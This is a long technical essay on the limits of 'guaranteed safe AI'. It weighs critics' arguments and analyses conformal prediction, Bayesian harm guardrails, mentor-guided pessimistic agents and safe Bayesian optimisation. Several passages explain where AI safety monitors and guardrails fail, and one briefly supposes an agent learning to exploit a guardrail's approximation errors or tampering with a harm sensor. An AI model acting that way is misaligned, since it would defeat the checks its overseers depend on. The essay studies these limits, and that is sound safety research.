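In a column for mathematicians, *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise argued that Fetzer had described a limit on all applied mathematics. A proof about the area of a field or the orbit of a satellite also concerns a model, and people rely on it because they have reason to think that the model fits. People can model computers well because they build and understand them, but a computer's users and surroundings are much harder to model. Barwise wrote that modelling the solar system was "a piece of cake" compared with modelling a user's beliefs and desires.

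Even the meaning of the quotation that started the argument depended on this point. A reader noticed that Barwise had quoted Hoare without the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that the missing words did not settle the question, because "environment" could mean a computer's physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them.

Barwise's comparison helps separate two claims that critics of guarantees often make together. The *weak thesis* is that a proof concerns a model and applies to the world only as far as the model fits it. The *strong thesis* is that checking this fit is as hard as the original safety problem, so the proof achieves little.

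The weak thesis is true, and Smith and Fetzer both argue well for it. But it is no reason to prefer another method, because every method, including testing, depends on a similar assumption. It does count against calling a system "provably safe" without stating the conditions. Only the strong thesis would show that researchers should put their effort elsewhere. Arguments about all models cannot establish it, because some models are much easier to check than others.

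### Dickson's case against proofs about the physical world

Andrew Dickson argues that nobody will soon have an adequate model of the AI threats people fear most. His first example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make the landing software fail, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%. Dickson considers such an improvement worth having but far short of a guarantee that a machine will do no harm.

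Many of the feared harms also involve human bodies and minds. Dickson argues that to predict exactly what a new virus would do to a person, scientists would have to simulate the virus and the body together for years. In 2022 a leading research team simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Scientists would also need to know the body's initial state in detail. A Google team's map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 million gigabytes.

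Ammann replied, as described in the previous section, that a sound model of whether the virus can enter human cells would be enough. This answers the argument from simulation, because such a model needs far less detail and can allow for many initial states. It does not answer Dickson's separate point that a DNA sequence can do harm in several ways. For instance, someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert it directly into a person's cells. A sound model of how viruses enter cells would not cover that, so the guarantee still depends on somebody having listed all the routes to harm.

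Ammann also says a guarantee need not promise complete safety, since a proof can instead bound the probability of harm. When a commenter made the same point earlier, Dickson replied that limiting the chance of making a bioweapon to 1% would be little use, because a single failure could be catastrophic and people would be trying to cause one. Dickson also suspects that a guarantee with 50% confidence would need almost as detailed a model as one with nearly 100%. That would be true of a model that has to reproduce the whole process, but not of one that relies on a simple physical limit, such as a motor's top speed.

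Dickson also objects that buyers cannot tell whether the machine they have is the one the proof describes. It may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and a person using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine at all. Ammann proposes cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware. These would help, although someone would then have to check the hardware.

Dickson expected AI to get better at proving theorems but doubted that it would soon help much with models and specifications. AI has since become very good at mathematical proof. If Dickson is right about models, this progress makes the difficulty of producing them more noticeable, because proof is no longer the main obstacle.

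### Would the effort do more good in threat modelling?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a more practical objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that about a million developers use to test programs on randomly generated inputs, and wants formal verification to remain part of AI safety research. But Hatfield-Dodds concludes that with the guaranteed safe AI framework, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Its supporters would still have to convince people that the world model matches the real world. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer them to spend the time on *threat modelling*, which means listing what could go wrong and working out why each item would or would not be a problem.

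Another objection in the talk is that even a small modern AI model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Ammann agrees but considers this irrelevant, because the framework checks a system's outputs against a world model rather than trying to prove things about the whole neural network.

The bound on total risk from the first section (the risk if the assumptions hold plus the probability that they fail) helps to show when Hatfield-Dodds is right about priorities. Suppose a learning system has a 10% risk of causing harm if all the assumptions are true, and there is a 5% chance that one of them is false, so the bound is 15%. A proof that almost eliminates the first risk lowers the bound to about 5%, whereas threat modelling that halves the doubt about the assumptions lowers it only to 12.5%. After that proof, a stronger one would achieve almost nothing, but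 halving the doubt would lower the bound from about 5% to about 2.5%. The best use of further work therefore depends on which of the two numbers is larger. This may well be the risk from the learner for a robot arm in a fenced cell, but is more likely to be the doubt about the model for a system that advises millions of people.

The two methods also overlap. An engineer who has listed the threats must still show that the safeguards stop each one. A proof can show this for every behaviour the model allows, but it cannot show that the list is complete.

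Hatfield-Dodds also objects that supporters use closed, well-understood settings to argue that guarantees are feasible, but talk about powerful general-purpose AI when explaining why guarantees matter. Ammann replies that many narrow applications could together cover a great deal, and that secure infrastructure would limit the damage a hostile person or AI system could do. Omohundro likewise describes the goal as protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI. Hatfield-Dodds agrees that better software security would be valuable but does not regard it as a plan for making AI itself safe. Protecting infrastructure is a more defensible goal, but a smaller one than the phrase "guaranteed safe AI" suggests.

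### When someone can check an assumption separately

The strong thesis is false in at least some cases. Suppose a neural network drives a car, and a shield brakes whenever the car gets too close to an obstacle. If the car travels at speed v and its brakes slow it at a constant rate a, it stops within a distance of:

v² / 2a

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, stops in 25 metres, ignoring the time the brakes take to engage. The guarantee depends on that braking rate. Here the proof replaces a hard question about the neural network with an easier one about the brakes. An engineer can measure the braking rate on a test track in a day without knowing anything about the network, and the car can check it again each time it brakes. Showing by tests alone that the network always brakes in time would take far longer.

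The guarantee also assumes that the car's cameras detect every obstacle within 25 metres. They might miss a child in an unusual costume or a mattress on the road. To check this assumption, engineers would have to know how the vision system responds to everything that could appear on a road. That is most of what made the original problem hard, so the strong thesis is close to true for this part of the guarantee.

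| Assumption | How someone could check it | Compared with the original safety problem |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes slow the car by at least 8 m/s every second on a dry road | Measure it on a test track | Much easier |
| The machine runs the program that the proof covers | Inspect the hardware and check a cryptographic signature | Easier, if the hardware is open to inspection |
| Nobody near a robot arm moves faster than 2 m/s | Measure how people move at work | Easier, though the sample may miss rare movements |
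| The cameras detect every obstacle in the car's path | Test them on every kind of scene | About as hard |
| The list of possible harms is complete | No known procedure | The same problem |

An assumption is easiest to check when it concerns a quantity that people can measure independently of the learner and under reproducible conditions. Smith made a similar distinction between domains where relevant objects and relationships are clear in advance, such as warehouse stock, and those that depend on human intentions, such as negotiations. Ammann makes nearly the same distinction, recommending the approach for electrical grids but not for chatbots. The two sides therefore agree more about where guarantees can work than their general statements suggest.

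Both sides of the argument use bridges as an example. De Millo and colleagues pointed out that nobody can deduce that a bridge will stand, and that engineers trust their stress equations because they see bridges standing. Omohundro, who defends formal methods, replies to Dickson that engineers have turned this experience into precise design rules, and that a computer could prove that a new design follows them. Both points are sound. The proof would show that the design follows the rules, but the evidence for the rules comes from more than a century of bridges, and advanced AI systems have no comparable record.

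A programmer in the discussion of Dickson's argument describes a problem that is hard even without any physics. A proof can show that a program meets its own specification, but it is much harder to show that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database through a series of ordinary requests. That proof would have to describe every system the program might contact, including faults that nobody has found yet. In general, it is easier to prove that a system will behave as its designers intend than to prove that it will not harm anything else.

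### The cost of a cautious model

If an assumption is hard to check, defenders of a guarantee can make it more cautious. The car's designers, for example, could assume that the road is always icy instead of dry. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 1 metre per second every second, so it would need 200 metres to stop from 72 km/h. A shield built on this assumption would rarely overestimate the brakes. But to stop within 25 metres, the car could never exceed about 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h, even on a dry road.

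Critics expect this problem to be far worse in complicated settings. In a reply to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that people could build sound models of such settings that still permit anything useful. Another critic asked what a sound model of human psychology would look like. If it has to include every way a person might react to a sentence, it will include harmful reactions to almost any sentence, so the verifier will approve nothing and the guarantee, though true, will be useless.

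Supporters can recover some of the lost usefulness by measuring more. If a car has a reliable ice sensor, they could assume good braking on dry roads and poor braking on icy ones, although the guarantee would then depend on the sensor. Each refinement like this makes the system more useful but adds an assumption that someone has to check. That is worthwhile when the assumption is about a road surface, but nobody has shown an equivalent for human psychology, and Ammann doesn't claim to have one. Hatfield-Dodds asked for a working demonstration instead of more argument, which is a fair test of whether models can be both sound and useful beyond the simpler cases.

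### Dietterich and the open world

The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich objected to an essay arguing that engineers could design provably safe self-driving cars. He thought the essay followed standard safety engineering, which deals well with known hazards such as brake failure. But an open world also contains hazards that nobody has listed. For example, pedestrians, toddlers and kangaroos all move differently, and companies keep selling new kinds of personal transport.

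A car could handle such surprises safely by slowing down if it always knew when it did not understand a situation. To know this, it needs an internal representation in which unfamiliar things look different from familiar ones. If the vision system represents a strange object as ordinary road, no later calculation will recover the difference. Dietterich believes that nobody can guarantee that a representation will separate the two. He concludes that nobody can prove a system safe in an open world, because the proof would require the system to always know what it does not understand.

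This is a serious problem for the run-time monitors that defenders rely on when a model might be wrong. A monitor on a heated tank compares a thermometer reading with a permitted range, so it can detect an abnormal temperature without identifying its cause, but a monitor on a car may have to rely on the same kind of vision system that made the mistake. Safety may not require perfect knowledge, since a car that overestimated its uncertainty would still be safe. But it would then stop for shadows and plastic bags, so caution would again make the system less useful.

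Dietterich added that safety also depends on the organisation that maintains a system after its release, and warned, citing Leveson's work on accidents, that budget cuts and staff turnover tend to make complex systems riskier over time. A proof completed before release cannot prevent that rise in risk.

The essay's author agreed that nobody can prove safety in an open world in general, but defended the narrower goal of designing cars that do not cause accidents. Similarly, programmers can prove that code is free of certain technical flaws, even though a criminal might still trick an employee into revealing a password. The author argued that it would be a mistake to delay work on the solvable problem until the other was solved.

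Dietterich then suggested renaming the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means "apart from". Researchers would state their assumptions explicitly and measure progress by how far they could shrink them. The author welcomed the idea and added the qualification to the essay's title. Another participant had suggested something similar when the original term was coined and regretted that it had not caught on, but admitted that the longer name was not catchy. That participant preferred "guarantee" because shops also use the word for promises about their goods, so it suggests a standard to meet without overstating what has been proved.

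## The view that data should replace what experts supply

People supplied most of the disputed assumptions discussed so far, such as the drone's equations, the speed limit on human joints and the list of permitted DNA sequences. Some researchers hope to rely much less on people and have learning systems get what they need from data, so that a guarantee depends only on weak, general conditions. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Florent Delgrange hopes for agents that "will not rely on externally imposed models or post-hoc safety checks", although a user or a language model would still supply the specification. Researchers who try to estimate smoothness bounds from data, or to learn shields from experience, have the same motive.

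Any attempt to replace expert input with data faces the problem, argued in the first section, that data cannot reveal whether an untried action is fatal. Conformal prediction, a Bayesian bound on harm, and learning from a mentor each replace some expert input with data, but each also needs an assumption about how the data relate to the future, and the data cannot establish that assumption.

### Conformal prediction

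Suppose a warehouse robot uses a neural network to predict where a nearby person will be in one second. Nobody can tell from the network's workings how large its errors will be. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the early 2000s, adds a margin of error and guarantees how often the true outcome will fall within it. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most common version, which works as follows:

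1. Choose a score that measures how badly a prediction fits the outcome. For the robot, this could be the distance between the person's predicted and actual positions.
2. Collect n calibration examples that the network did not see in training, and calculate the score for each.
3. Choose an error rate α, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call this score q.
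4. For each new case, treat every outcome with a score of q or less as possible.

With 999 calibration examples and an error rate of 5%, the position is 1,000 × 0.95, so q is the 950th smallest score. If that score is 0.6 metres, the robot must allow for the person being anywhere within 0.6 metres of the predicted position. The guarantee is:

1 − α ≤ P(the outcome is in the predicted set) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

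Here the probability is between 95% and 95.1% (the upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal). This is because, if the new case is like the 999 old ones, its score is equally likely to be in any of the 1,000 positions when all the scores are ranked. It therefore has a 950 in 1,000 chance of being among the lowest 950, in which case the person is inside the circle.

This argument uses no information about how the network works or how people walk, so the guarantee holds even if the network is bad. But a bad network makes large errors, so q might be 5 metres and the robot could hardly move. Any score also gives 95% coverage, but a poor one makes the predicted sets too large to be useful. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call the choice of score "the single most important decision" in practice. A score that divides each error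 by an estimate of the network's uncertainty, for example, could give a small circle around someone standing still and a large one around someone approaching a corner.

Researchers have already applied the method to robot safety. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses it to limit the chance that a robot's shield accepts an action that would spill a bottle. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) applies it to learned safety filters.

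The method is much less practical for rare disasters. The position in step 3 cannot be higher than n, the number of examples, so n must be at least 1/α − 1, where α is the error rate. An error rate of 5% needs only 19 examples, but one in a million needs 999,999. With fewer, the robot would have to treat the whole warehouse as occupied.

### What an average can hide

The 95% figure is an average over everyone the robot meets. Suppose nine tenths of them are walking normally and the rest are pushing trolleys. The circle might contain 99% of the walkers but only 59% of the trolley-pushers:

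0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95

The guarantee holds even though the robot is wrong about trolley-pushers 41% of the time. The guarantee also averages over the different sets of calibration examples the engineers might have collected. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 examples and a 90% target, the coverage a user actually gets is typically between 88% and 92%.

Engineers can fix the problem with trolleys by calibrating separately for examples with and without them. About 100 of the 999 examples would include trolleys, which is enough to calculate a separate q for that group. But someone has to realise that trolleys matter and record which examples include them.

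Nobody can extend this to every possible situation. For inputs that vary continuously, such as a person's exact speed and position, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a procedure guaranteeing 95% coverage for every individual input, whatever process produces the data, can do no better than one that ignores the data. Such a procedure would answer "anything is possible" 95% of the time and give an empty set otherwise. To prove this, they compare the ordinary world with one in which the outcome is completely different at one exact input. The data would almost certainly not include that input, so the procedure could not tell the two worlds apart. The first section's argument about untried actions used a similar pair of worlds.

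### When the future differs from the calibration data

Conformal prediction assumes *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the order of the cases, including the new one, would not change the probability of the sequence. Independent cases from the same source are exchangeable. The robot's cases would not be if engineers calibrated it in a quiet week and then used it in the Christmas rush, when people run. Its errors would tend to be larger than during calibration, so the new score would no longer be equally likely to fall at any rank among the calibration scores.

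Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, found this problem in Australian electricity data. They aimed for 90% coverage, but the standard method fell far below that for a long period. They also prove a limit on how much coverage a user can lose:

loss of coverage ≤ (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ)

Here wᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1 the user assigns to calibration example i. The distance dᵢ, also between 0 and 1, measures how much the probabilities would change if example i and the new case swapped places. If all 999 examples have a weight of 1 and a distance of 0.1, the guaranteed coverage falls from 95% to about 85%. If conditions change gradually, giving more weight to recent examples reduces the loss of coverage.

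The user must choose the weights in advance, without knowing the distances. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that anyone using the method implicitly assumes that the weighted sum is small. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives a generally tighter limit by measuring the distances differently, but the distances still depend on the unknown future. Another method gives more weight to the kinds of case that will become more common. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that this helps only if somebody can estimate how much more common those cases will be. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) relies on a similar weighted assumption.

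A safety system can also change the data. If a robot starts keeping further away from people, they may begin to cut in front of it. Engineers would then have to recalibrate the system, which would change the robot's behaviour and people's reactions again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes this as a circular dependency.

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, calculate how strong feedback can be before a guarantee becomes impossible. They measure feedback by L, the most the data distribution can shift per unit of change in the predictor. They ask for coverage at an equilibrium, where retraining would leave the predictor unchanged. If L is 1 or more, no method with finite data can guarantee this coverage in every environment with that L and still rule out any outcome. If L is below 1, the data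 needed grows by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − L)², which is 4 when L is 0.5 and 100 when L is 0.9. Engineers would therefore need to know how strongly people react to the robot, and the original calibration data do not contain this information.

The data do replace one important piece of expert input, since no engineer has to guess the 0.6-metre margin. People still have to choose:

- the score, which largely determines whether the predicted sets are small enough to be useful;
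- the error rate, and what the robot does with the predicted set;
- the groups that need separate calibration;
- where and when to collect the calibration examples;
- how to correct for changes in conditions, and when the examples are too old to use.

### A bound on harm from competing theories

Conformal prediction needs past examples of whatever outcome it predicts, which is a serious drawback if a single occurrence would be a disaster. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, instead propose a learner that considers many theories of how the world works. A guardrail blocks an action if any theory that remains plausible gives it too high a probability of harm.

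They compare this to a committee in which each member has a different theory and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could miss a danger that only the correct member sees. If the committee always uses the highest estimate of harm, it cannot underestimate the true risk. The difficulty is deciding whose theories are plausible enough to count.

The learner starts by giving each theory a *prior*, a weight for how probable the theory is before any data arrive. The weights add up to 1. After each observation, the learner multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory assigned to that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again. The updated weight is the theory's *posterior*.

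If the observations are independent and come from a fixed source, the posterior eventually concentrates on the true theory. Bengio and colleagues prove that after enough data, one suitably cautious theory gives an upper bound on the true probability of harm. But the theorem does not specify how much data is enough. An agent's observations are also rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next.

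They therefore prove another version that does not need independence. Let P₀ be the true theory's prior and Pₜ its posterior after t observations. Define Wₜ as 1/Pₜ, which rises when the true theory loses weight. If the next observation is z, the updating rule gives:

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ × m(z) / p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of z according to the true theory, and m(z) is the average probability of z across all the theories, weighted by their current posteriors. The expected value of Wₜ₊₁ is the sum, over every possible z, of its value for that z times the probability of z. The true theory generates the data, so this probability is p(z), which cancels the p(z) in the formula. This leaves Wₜ multiplied by the sum of m(z) over the possible observations. That sum cannot exceed 1, so W cannot rise on average.

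A result called Ville's inequality applies to any quantity that is never negative and cannot rise on average. The probability that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. Similarly, a gambler who plays only fair games and cannot borrow has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever turning £1 into £100. Setting k to 1/δ gives the result that Bengio and colleagues prove. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following is true at every time t:

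Pₜ ≥ δ × P₀

If the learner keeps every theory whose posterior is at least δ × P₀, the true theory is very likely to be among them at all times. When it is, the true probability of harm is no higher than the highest probability given by any of these theories.

### How the most pessimistic theory sets the bound

Suppose the true theory has a prior of 10⁻⁶ and the designers accept a 1% chance that the bound fails, so δ is 0.01. The learner must then keep every theory with a posterior of at least 10⁻⁸. The posteriors add up to 1, so up to 10⁸ theories could qualify. (The paper uses a slightly wider set, which can also hold only about 10⁸ theories.)

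Suppose that nearly all the weight is on theories that give an action a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, while one theory with a posterior of 2 × 10⁻⁸ gives it a 90% chance. The weighted average is still about 1 in 10,000, but the bound is 90%, so the guardrail will block the action. More data would help only if the pessimistic theory made worse predictions about what the learner observes. If that theory differs from the truth only about the blocked action, it may never lose weight relative to the truth, because the learner never takes that action.

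The cutoff also depends on P₀, the weight the true theory started with. Nobody knows this weight, because nobody knows which theory is true, so someone has to estimate how small it might be and set the cutoff low enough to keep the true theory. If the estimate is too high, the learner may discard that theory.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated game. At each step, an agent chose one of ten options and received a random reward, but the game exploded if the reward was too high. The agent began with equal belief in each of 1,024 possible rules for the average rewards, one of which was true. With a very low cutoff, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. With a high cutoff, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At cutoffs in between, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that used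 the average probability of harm across all the theories. To satisfy the theorem with a 1% chance of failure, the cutoff must be below about 0.00001, where the guardrail is extremely cautious.

A guardrail that knew the true rule still allowed many explosions when it accepted actions with up to a 10% chance of harm. Twenty-five actions in a row, each with a 10% chance of causing an explosion, would have a 93% chance of causing at least one. Even when the guardrail had perfect knowledge of the world, the designers had to choose how much risk to accept, and a poor choice made the agent unsafe.

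### Realizability

The proof works only if the true theory has a prior above zero. This requires *realizability*, the assumption that the true description of the world is among the hypotheses a learner considers. Bengio and colleagues illustrate what can happen without it using a fair coin and a learner that considers only two theories, that the coin lands heads 70% of the time or 30% of the time. However long the tosses continue, the learner will keep switching between being almost certain of one theory and almost certain of the other.

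For the warehouse robot, the failure could be more dangerous. If none of its theories allows for oil on the floor, they may all predict that it will stop in time, so choosing the most pessimistic one would not help. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb made the same kind of mistake when they left lithium-7 out of their model.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that realizability makes the approach circular. To check realizability for a system with a wide range of uses, people would have to verify that the system can model the world well enough to predict harm, which the note calls "a restatement of the safety problem the bound was supposed to address".

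This is the previous section's strong thesis applied to a particular theorem. It is persuasive for a general-purpose AI system, because nobody has a way to check that a list of theories includes the truth about the whole world. It is much weaker for closed systems. In the explosion game, for example, the designers had written the game, so they knew that one of the 1,024 rules was true.

Designers could also make the list so long that the truth is almost certainly on it. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, suggest a set that includes, roughly speaking, every world that a computer program could simulate. This makes realizability much easier to accept, but the calculations become impossible in general. The prior weight also has to be spread across many more theories, which makes the guardrail less useful. If the prior halves for each extra bit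 needed to describe a theory, a 100-bit theory has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰. With δ at 0.01, up to about 10³² theories could then qualify, and the most pessimistic of them would set the bound.

The note also says that the guarantee has no approximate version if realizability fails. That is true of the bound on harm, but Bengio and colleagues point out a partial fallback when the data are independent, which is that the learner's beliefs concentrate on the theories that come closest to the truth in predicting the observations. But a theory can predict ordinary observations well and still be badly wrong about a rare disaster. Bengio and colleagues list deriving bounds from partial theories as an open problem. Solving it might remove the need for one theory that describes everything correctly.

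Data about harm can also fail to show which theory is correct. Suppose one theory predicts when harm happens and another predicts when a sensor records it. Their predictions are identical while the sensor works, so no amount of data from that period can distinguish them. If the sensor fails, the data will support the wrong theory. A low enough cutoff keeps both theories in the set, and the guardrail could then block the first attempt to tamper with the sensor, provided that tampering is harm under the correct theory.

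Developers do not have to write a formal definition of harm, but they do have to provide data from which the learner can infer one. Bengio and colleagues leave that task to future work. A real system would also have to approximate the posteriors, perhaps with another neural network, and an agent might learn to exploit its errors. People would therefore still supply:

- the theories and their priors;
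- the acceptable chance that the bound fails, and an estimate of the true theory's prior;
- the highest probability of harm at which an action may go ahead;
- the evidence from which the learner infers what counts as harm;
- the method of approximation, and a safety margin for its errors.

### Learning from a mentor

A learner that gives so much weight to pessimistic theories may end up doing almost nothing. To prevent this, Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, which can be a person or a policy that people already trust. Their agent keeps its most probable models of the world, adding them in order until their combined posterior probability reaches a chosen threshold, β. It then looks for the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. If the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every plan might earn nothing, the agent lets the mentor choose the next action.

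They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. For an event E, the probability of this is at least:

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior of the true model. The proof uses a twin of the true world that behaves identically until E happens and gives zero reward for ever afterwards. The number c is the twin's prior divided by w. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the two worlds, so the ratio of their weights does not change. If β is high enough, the twin remains among the models the agent considers. Any plan that causes E immediately then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor. If w is 10⁻⁶ and c is 0.01, limiting the chance of failure to 1% requires a β of 0.9999999999.

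This approach removes an important piece of expert input, because nobody has to list the disasters in advance. The theorem covers every event that a program could recognise within certain limits on time and memory, including events nobody has thought of, so the critics' objection about incomplete lists of harms has less force here. But the agent avoids harmless new events for the same reason, so what it can do depends heavily on what the mentor has already done.

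Cohen and Hutter attribute the agent's safety to its pessimism and treat the mentor's performance as a minimum, which they prove the agent eventually matches or exceeds. But the arrangement's safety also depends on the mentor. The theorem does not cover events that the mentor causes, and the mentor may make many of the early decisions. A mentor's mistake can also remove the agent's protection. If the mentor drives through a red light and the rewards continue as normal, this rules out the twin world in which running a red light ends all reward. The theorem then no longer guarantees that the agent won't run one too.

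However, the mentor for Cohen and Hutter's agent only has to act, which can be much easier than spotting danger in somebody else's plans. They note that supervisors who would never carry out a sequence of actions themselves may still fail to recognise that it will lead to disaster.

They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take. It may still take some of the mentor's actions more often than the mentor does. In their example, a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose heads or tails, and heads earns twice as much. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses heads more than half the time. Similarly, an agent could regularly take a risk that its mentor takes only occasionally.

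As the first section explained, access to a mentor is not sufficient in general. Cohen and Hutter show that their agent asks for help less often over time, but they give no limit on how many times it will ask. They also assume realizability for both the world and the mentor's way of acting. Letting the mentor act alone at first could greatly increase the weight on the true model before the agent takes over. The mentor's demonstrations would then partly replace a well-chosen prior, but the true model must still be among those the agent considers from the start.

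No computer could run the agent exactly except with very simple models. Anyone who built an approximate version would have to choose:

- a mentor whose actions are safe enough to serve as precedents;
- the possible models of the world and of the mentor, with their priors;
- the level of pessimism, β;
- the reward, which must stay above zero in the real world for the proof to work;
- the limits on time and memory that determine which events the theorem covers.

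## Safe Bayesian optimisation when the constants are guessed

Unlike Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, safe Bayesian optimisation has run on real machines, so we can compare the conditions in a safety theorem with the settings people used.

Bayesian optimisation finds good settings for a machine in few trials. When an engineer tunes two numbers in a drone's controller, for example, each trial is a real flight, which takes time and wears out the drone. A program builds a statistical model of how performance depends on the settings and uses it to choose the next trial. In the safe version, every setting the program tries must keep performance above a threshold, even while it is still learning. Researchers have applied such methods to drones, a particle accelerator and deep brain stimulation for tremor.

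### How SafeOpt decides what is safe

The best-known method is SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015. The user supplies a safety threshold, h, and at least one setting that is already known to be safe. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the results so far. For each setting x, this statistical model gives a best estimate of performance, μ(x), and an uncertainty, σ(x), which is small near the settings already tried and larger further away.
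2. Calculate a band of plausible values, from μ(x) − βσ(x) to μ(x) + βσ(x).
3. Expand the safe set. If ℓ(x) is the lower end of the band at a safe setting x, accept any setting x′ for which ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h. Here d is the distance between the two settings and L is a limit on how steeply performance can change.
4. Within the safe set, find the settings that might be the best and those that might help to expand the set. Try whichever of these has the widest band.

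Suppose the threshold is 0 and L is 10. At one safe setting, the best estimate is 5 and the uncertainty is 1. If β is 2, the lower end of the band is 3, so every setting within a distance of 0.3 joins the safe set. If β is 4, the lower end is 1 and the distance shrinks to 0.1. If β is 6, the lower end is −1 and no new setting qualifies.

If performance really does stay inside the band at every setting throughout the run, step 3 cannot admit an unsafe setting. The theorem therefore needs a β that makes the band wide enough. A commonly used formula is:

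β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

Here δ is the accepted chance that the band fails anywhere during the run, and R limits the random error in measurements. The term γ is the most that the measurements so far could have revealed about the function, and a computer can calculate or approximate it. B, the hardest of these quantities to supply, is an upper bound on the function's *norm*.

### What the constants assert

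The Lipschitz constant, L, is a maximum slope for performance, like the smoothness constant in the first section.

The *kernel* is a formula for how closely the results at two settings are related, usually based on the distance between the settings. Its length scale determines how far apart two settings must be before a result at one reveals little about the other.

The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm measures, with a single number, how large and how changeable a function is relative to the kernel. Suppose performance is +1 at one setting and −1 at another. If the settings are so far apart that their results are uncorrelated under the kernel, a function with a norm of about 1.4 can pass through both points. If they are close enough for a correlation of 0.9, any function through both points must have a norm of at least about 4.5. Choosing B means asserting that the true norm is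 no higher than B.

The same example shows why measurements cannot supply B. The two results prove that the norm is at least 4.5, but it could be much higher if performance plunges at some untried setting. The measurements so far would be the same either way, as in the first section's argument about two worlds. Further measurements can raise this lower limit, but they cannot establish an upper one.

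The norm also depends on dangerous settings that the algorithm is supposed to avoid. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system whose distance from its target is multiplied by a fixed number at every step. If the number is 0.9999, the system settles down, but if it is 1.0001, the system moves away exponentially. Such a tiny change in the setting has an enormous effect on performance, so unsafe settings alone can make the norm huge.

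Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that would let an engineer turn realistic knowledge of a machine into a numerical bound, except in trivial cases.

### What engineers used instead of the formula

As far as Fiedler and colleagues knew, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the formula for β with a heuristic. Researchers typically set β to a constant value of 2, 3 or 4. The theorem does not apply to these implementations, because the chosen value is not based on the function's norm.

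Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, proved a safety theorem whose formula for the width of the band includes B. They then remarked that this width "may be impractically conservative for experiments" and instead used a multiplier of 2 to tune a real quadrotor drone. They also dropped the Lipschitz constant, which they considered hard to specify, and accepted any setting where the whole band lay above the threshold. They proved that dropping the constant is safe, but only if the width of the band still follows the formula.

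Berkenkamp and colleagues explained that a constant multiplier roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial, whereas the theorem limits it over the whole run. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the average. If each of 30 independent trials carried that risk, the chance of at least one failure would be about 50%. The real risk is usually lower, because many trials take place well inside the safe region.

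### What happens when the constants are wrong

Fiedler and colleagues tested the heuristic on artificial functions, for which they could calculate every constant. They generated 100 random functions of one variable, each with a norm of 10, and set the safety threshold slightly below each function's average value. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function with random measurement errors. Since β can never be smaller than B, the theorem requires a β of more than 10 for these functions, which is more than five times the usual heuristic of 2.

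For the function with the most violations, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs with β = 2 tried at least one unsafe setting. None did when β was calculated from a valid formula, using the correct norm and an accepted failure rate of 1%. When the same formula was used with an incorrect norm of 2.5, 1,338 runs (13.4%) tried an unsafe setting, even though the accepted failure rate was still 1%.

| Version | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average of 100 functions | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
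|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm set to 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
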